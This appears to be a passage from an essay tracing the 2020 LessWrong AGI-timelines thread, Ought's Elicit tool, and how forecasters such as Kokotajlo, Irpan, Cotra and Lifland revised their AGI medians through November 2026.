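Several participants built these forecasts from their AGI timelines. One took a distribution close to the August average, added a short delay and multiplied by about 50%, their estimate of the chance that AGI would turn out badly. Another objected that published estimates averaged closer to 30%, and suspected that even these were too high because people who think the danger is small rarely estimate it. The first participant conceded that 40% might have been better. Michael Aird, who supplied the example forecast, had also drawn on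 the August thread and warned readers against treating his numbers as independent of it. Mistakes in the August forecasts could therefore carry over into the new average.

Ought and LessWrong then added a simpler tool, announced in *Embedded Interactive Predictions on LessWrong*. Users could place a yes-or-no question inside a post, and readers could answer it by clicking on a scale. That November, a collection of these questions covered many of the disagreements from the August thread. The collection defined AGI as a single system that at least matches any human at almost all economically relevant cognitive tasks, which partly provided the shared interpretation Ngo had wanted.

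Readers estimated whether AGI would come from deep learning with small variations, from one to three more insights as important as deep learning, or from more than three. They also estimated whether scaling would stop improving AI before AGI arrived, whether there would be another "AI winter" of reduced funding and interest, and whether AGI would cause an existential catastrophe. Since these questions had no dates, the answers could not produce a new median date for AGI.

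One commenter was surprised by how many readers expected to need more insights on the level of deep learning. The highest estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe was at one point 85%. Kokotajlo gave 53%, but 93% if the existing community of AI alignment researchers stopped its work. A reader pointed out that he was therefore giving the community about a 43% chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise happen, since (93 − 53)/93 = 0.43, and that he saw only a 7% chance of things going well without it. Kokotajlo replied that he had answered quickly and might have made a mistake, but on reflection he still thought the 7% was right.

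Another participant found an inconsistency in their own answers. Four of the questions asked for the chance of catastrophe, the chance that the world economy would double over four years before it first doubled in one, and the chance of catastrophe with and without that slower doubling. Any three of these answers determine the fourth. The participant intuitively put the chance of catastrophe without the slower doubling at 41%, but their other three answers implied 47.6%. The original wording had asked when economic *growth* would double, which could mean a rise from 0.5% to 1% a year, and Ngo added corrected versions after a reader noticed.

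### What became of Elicit

In October 2020, Ought still planned to develop Elicit as a forecasting tool, with language models that would find base rates, suggest factors the user had missed and turn vague statements such as "Most likely above 50" into distributions. The following month, Ought opened a database of yes-or-no questions and held a tournament in which every question had an answer within a week, so that participants, unlike people forecasting AGI, could quickly learn how accurate they were. Ought then shifted its focus to the research assistant.

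Ought (2023) announced in September that it had sold Elicit's intellectual property to a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission, and that most of its staff had moved there. An independent board of Owain Evans, Paul Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt made the decision, and Ought kept a stake in the new company. The company, also called Elicit, raised $9 million in seed funding and chose researchers as its first users.

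LessWrong kept the yes-or-no questions. At the end of 2024, *2025 Prediction Thread* (habryka, 2024) introduced a new version that let users turn any sentence in a comment into a prediction. The developer jimrandomh said there that the feature no longer had any link to Elicit, though the name remained in a user setting and in the site's code.

The August 2020 snapshots were stored outside LessWrong, at Elicit's old address on Ought's website. Their links work only if somebody still maintains that service, which is unclear. Without it, the curves survive only in screenshots, and the numbers for each bin survive only where forecasters also typed them into their comments.

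## How forecasts have changed since, 2021 to 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo, Matthew Barnett, Rohin Shah and Mati Roy later returned to the thread with new forecasts. All four expected AGI earlier than they had before, even though the passing of years without AGI would by itself push a forecast later.

### What waiting does to a median

If a forecaster gave a 10% chance that AGI would arrive before today, and it hasn't, the new median is the date that splits the remaining 90% in half. That date is the old 55th percentile (10% + 45%). In general, if the old forecast gave a probability *p* of arrival before today, the new median is the date by which it gave a probability of (1 + *p*)/2.

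datscilly's rule for counting from 1956 shows how large the effect can be. In 2020 it gave a median of 2084. By 2026 the field had gone 70 years without AGI, which makes the median 2096. Each year of waiting moves it two years later. The thread's combined forecast had about a tenth of its probability before December 2026, and its curve is so low after the 2047 median that moving up five percentage points could take nearly nine years. A forecaster whose median stays the same has therefore seen evidence for an earlier date, or has changed their mind about the old evidence.

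### Barnett, Shah, Roy and Irpan

Barnett moved his median from 2079 to about 2060 in an undated addition to his comment, apparently before the 2022 essay in which he gave 2047. He cut his probability that AGI would arrive after 2100 from 39% to about 25%. He no longer thought it implausible that AI development could take up more than 1% of GDP in the near future. He kept a fairly late date mostly because of possible delays, such as regulation, unreliable systems and the difficulty of automating physical labor and management.

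Shah's new median was about 2045. He also changed what he was forecasting, from the end of a model's training to its visible economic impact. That alone should have made the date later, so he had changed his mind by more than the dates suggest. He gave three reasons for expecting transformative AI sooner:

- Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report left out the help that weaker AI would give to AI research.
- Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so developers might get more from many runs of a weaker model than from a few runs of one as capable as a brain.
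- Training on short tasks with quick feedback now looked more likely to be enough.

Shah also expected regulation and the difficulty of making systems robust to delay transformative AI. He noticed that his median in 2019 had been around 2040, so he still expected it later than he had before reading Cotra's report.

Roy had given a 21% chance of AGI during the rest of the century. The later forecast put 18% before 2033, 18% on each of the next two decades and 28% after 2070 or never, for a median of about 2051. The change seems to have come largely from rewording the question. Roy found it easy to imagine an AI that beats people at any game but much harder to imagine one that beats them at any task, although a game is a task with a well-defined goal. Roy concluded that the old forecast had really been about specifying what people want, such as a clean home with no harm done. In March 2022,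 after someone had spent hours explaining the case for scaling, Roy reported seeing a path to AGI by 2040.

Alex Irpan, whose essay had inspired the thread, revised his forecast in January 2024. Irpan (2024) kept his definition of AGI and his 50% and 90% dates, 2045 and 2070, but moved the 10% date from 2035 to 2028 and gave a 25% chance by 2035. He thought AGI would come soon if scaling kept working, but would have to wait a long time for new ideas if it stopped. The evidence since 2020 favored scaling, so he raised the probability of the early years. He also raised the share of progress he attributed to computing power from 65% to 80%.

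In 2020 he had expected it to be very hard to give a next-word predictor any notion of intent. Developers then found they could get close enough by training models further on examples of instructions. A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained this way outperformed an untuned one with 175 billion.

In 2020, Irpan had also written a story about how AGI might come soon, in which a popular app earned enough money to pay for larger models. He had judged it unlikely because many things had to go right. After ChatGPT, he wrote that "everything I thought was unlikely came true". His main remaining doubt was about data, since developers had already used most of the public internet and would need models to generate good training material.

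### Kokotajlo's median

About a year after the thread, Kokotajlo gave a median of 2030, down from the end of 2034. He had also become less confident about the years before 2025, because scaling required a lot of software engineering as well as money, and an increase of four or more orders of magnitude would require new chip factories.

Kokotajlo later helped found the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) collects his medians. It gives his August 2021 median as 2029, but he recalled that figure in 2022, whereas he posted his 2030 forecast in the thread when he made it.

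| When he gave it | Median for AGI |
|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2050 |
| August 2020 (the thread) | End of 2034 |
| About August 2021 | 2030 |
| December 2022 | 2027 |
| February 2025 | 2028 |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 |

The largest change came in 2020 itself, when one forecaster's median moved about 15 years within months. His earlier median of 2050 is a rough inference from the 40% chance by 2040 that he had entered on Metaculus.

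*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described a world in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. That was the group's most likely year, but Kokotajlo's median was already 2028. His median later moved back by about two and a half years. Several newspapers reporting that he had delayed his prediction compared the 2027 date with the output of the group's new model, which by default used a colleague's estimates instead of his.

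One reason he moved his forecast later was an argument he found persuasive in February 2025. Its method is to estimate when AI will master a set of benchmark tasks, then add time for the gaps between those tasks and real work. Another reason was the group's new model, presented that December in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. Much of the difference came from assuming that AI would speed up AI research less before it could fully automate coding.

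The direction reversed in 2026, when the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. The forecast relied on measurements of how long a programming task AI can complete, made by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Kokotajlo now thought this length was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also lowered the task length required for an Automated Coder from three years of human work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That second change, based more on judgment than measurement, brings the date forward by about six months on its own if the doubling time stays at four months.

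By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred to extrapolate from "uplift", the number of times faster AI makes a company's programmers. Their simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The quantity therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

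log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 21 months,

and gives a date of May 2028. If uplift were only 1.04, which he considered something like a lower bound, the same calculation would give the spring of 2030. His final median, which combined a fuller model with two other methods, was November 2027.

### Two predictions from 2020

Ethan Perez's path to prosaic AGI had three stages: language, then vision, then action. The earliest finish for the second stage within his ranges was February 2024. In January 2024, Irpan named two models that already handled images, GPT-4V and Gemini. Useful action also came sooner than Perez's median of 2029. Claude Code, an AI agent for programming, came out in 2025 and reached an annualized revenue of over $2.5 billion within nine months.

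Perez predicted the order of events correctly but expected them to happen later than they did. He was less accurate about the method, since he expected language models to improve mainly by becoming up to 1,000 times larger than GPT-3. Research in 2022 showed that developers could get better performance from the same amount of computing power by training smaller models on more data.

Perez gave the third stage a 1/2 chance, so success at the first two should raise his estimate for prosaic AGI from 1/4 to 1/2. It is debatable whether the route still counts as prosaic. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) attributes much of the recent progress to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models could be a combination of existing techniques or one of the breakthroughs that Perez included in his other 75%.

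Tim Dettmers predicted that hardware would reach its physical limits within a couple of years and that models would not improve much further. The second part was wrong. Epoch AI fitted curves to four measures of AI capability and tested how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence that progress had sped up.

This shows that a limit on chips need not soon limit models, though it doesn't refute what Dettmers said about heat, atoms and the speed of light. The small model outperformed one more than 100 times its size without the help of better chips. Dettmers has kept his conclusion, and in December 2025 he published an essay titled *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. He was wrong about the plateau, but he could still be right that AGI won't happen under his strict definition of it.

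A commenter who admitted to being biased later wrote in the thread that Kokotajlo's "33% by 2026" was "looking pretty good". The figure doesn't fit well with the 39% he gave for the whole period before 2030, so it may come from a slide he added about his main model. AI that matches top experts at everything had not arrived by early December 2026, but an event with a 33% chance fails to happen two times out of three, so its absence is little evidence of whether the forecast was good. If a third of his probability did lie before 2027, the passing of those years without such AI would by itself have moved his median to the old 67th percentile, well after 2034. His median moved earlier instead, so he must have given a lot of weight to what he saw in between.

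### The wider community

Cotra's median for transformative AI moved from about 2050 to about 2040 in two years. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra raised the probability of its arriving by 2036 from roughly 15% to 35%, and gave 15% by 2030 and 60% by 2050. The change in the 2036 figure triples the odds, as if Cotra had seen evidence three times as likely in a world where transformative AI arrives by then as in one where it doesn't.

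Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague at the AI Futures Project, began with a later median than Kokotajlo and has changed it more. His median was 2060 in 2021, when he assumed that people drawn to AI safety were biased toward early dates. It fell to about 2050 in July 2022, after he had badly underestimated progress on a mathematics benchmark and a general knowledge benchmark. By mid-2024 it was 2035, and he attributed that year's second change at least partly to spending time around people who expected AGI soon. His forecast and theirs are therefore not independent evidence, though spending time with them may have been a good way to learn their arguments. His median reached 2031 in April 2025 and was back at 2035 by November.

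In 2023 Cotra, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, another AI forecaster, discussed their disagreements in a LessWrong dialogue, *AI Timelines*. One of the main ones was about transfer learning. Erdil thought AI would remain bad at applying what it had learned to new kinds of work, and that this would keep it from greatly speeding up AI research or the economy. Cotra replied that developers could train AI directly on machine learning research, which would speed up the field even if the AI was poor at everything else. All three said they would shorten their timelines substantially if an AI trained on one genre of video game could very quickly learn another.

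In Erdil's median scenario, individual AI companies would earn around $30 billion a year after ten years. A reader later calculated that OpenAI's revenue, $4 billion in 2024, would reach that level in 2026 if it kept tripling every year.

Most other forecasters also underestimated the pace of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Readers had accused Todd of believing company hype in an earlier article, but the forecasts in that article also underestimated progress.

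Kokotajlo's group made the opposite mistake and predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the speed in their scenario, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. These scores cover a year or two of benchmarks, revenue and similar measures. They are only indirect evidence about who will be right about AGI, because a forecaster can predict the trend correctly but misjudge how far it has to go to reach AGI.

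### November 2026

In the fall of 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. Their forecasts had moved later in the December 2025 update because they assumed that AI would provide little speedup before it could fully automate coding. That assumption now looked like a mistake.

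All the authors now expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the best human team in the world without AI. Kokotajlo had previously expected it soonest, giving it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually every task would arrive before 2028. Their extrapolations put the Superhuman AI Researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028, but the agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods depend on what Anthropic and its employees have reported about their own work.

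Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, largely endorsed METR's findings but thought people inferred too much from them. Evidence that AI speeds up AI research doesn't show that an AI that excels at this research would soon lead to AI that excels at everything else. People who expect a long wait usually expect it between those two stages, since other fields may need data that developers can't collect quickly. Tadepalli also suspected that more computing power for experiments had caused some of the acceleration.

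The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the shift toward earlier dates was right but overdue, because the AI companies had been describing their faster pace for months.

Erdil and Kokotajlo debated the question again on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast on November 27. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and Kokotajlo put it at more than 50% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). They disagreed mostly about whether AI could keep making itself much better with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. Erdil thought the evidence for this was too weak to justify high confidence. His median for full automation was 2040, seven years earlier than the median of the 2020 thread.

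Patel had changed his mind that month. In 2025, he had argued that models are poor at learning on the job (Patel, 2025). A model helping with an essay could improve after criticism, but it lost what it had learned about his preferences when the session ended. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that earlier in 2026 he would still have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it had advanced so quickly in mathematics.

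### Why the dates are hard to compare

These forecasters are predicting different events, which can shift their dates by years. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median was about a year later for AGI than for an Automated Coder, and Lifland's was about three years later. Irpan's definition covers 95% of economically valuable work, including physical work, and an AI could take over AI research long before it met that definition. In November 2020, Kokotajlo gave 2030 as his median for a "point of no return", which could come before or after AGI.

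The forecasts also differ in whether they allow for people's choices to slow AI progress. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if AI advanced as fast as is technically feasible. Some of its forecasters had already been assuming this, although their published notes implied that they allowed for slowdowns. Most of the 2020 forecasts, including Ben Pace's, did allow for slowdowns.

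Suppose someone gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving before 2029 if nobody slows it down, and a 25% chance that governments or companies slow it enough to prevent this. The overall chance is 0.75 × 60% = 45%. This person's median is before 2029 if slowdowns are excluded and after 2029 if they are included, although their beliefs about the technology are the same. To compare the thread with the AI Futures Project's current forecasts, readers would have to remove the probability that the thread's participants gave to catastrophe and deliberate delay. Removing all the probability after 2100, which gives the median of about 2041, removes too much, because some participants put probability there because they thought AGI was very hard to build.
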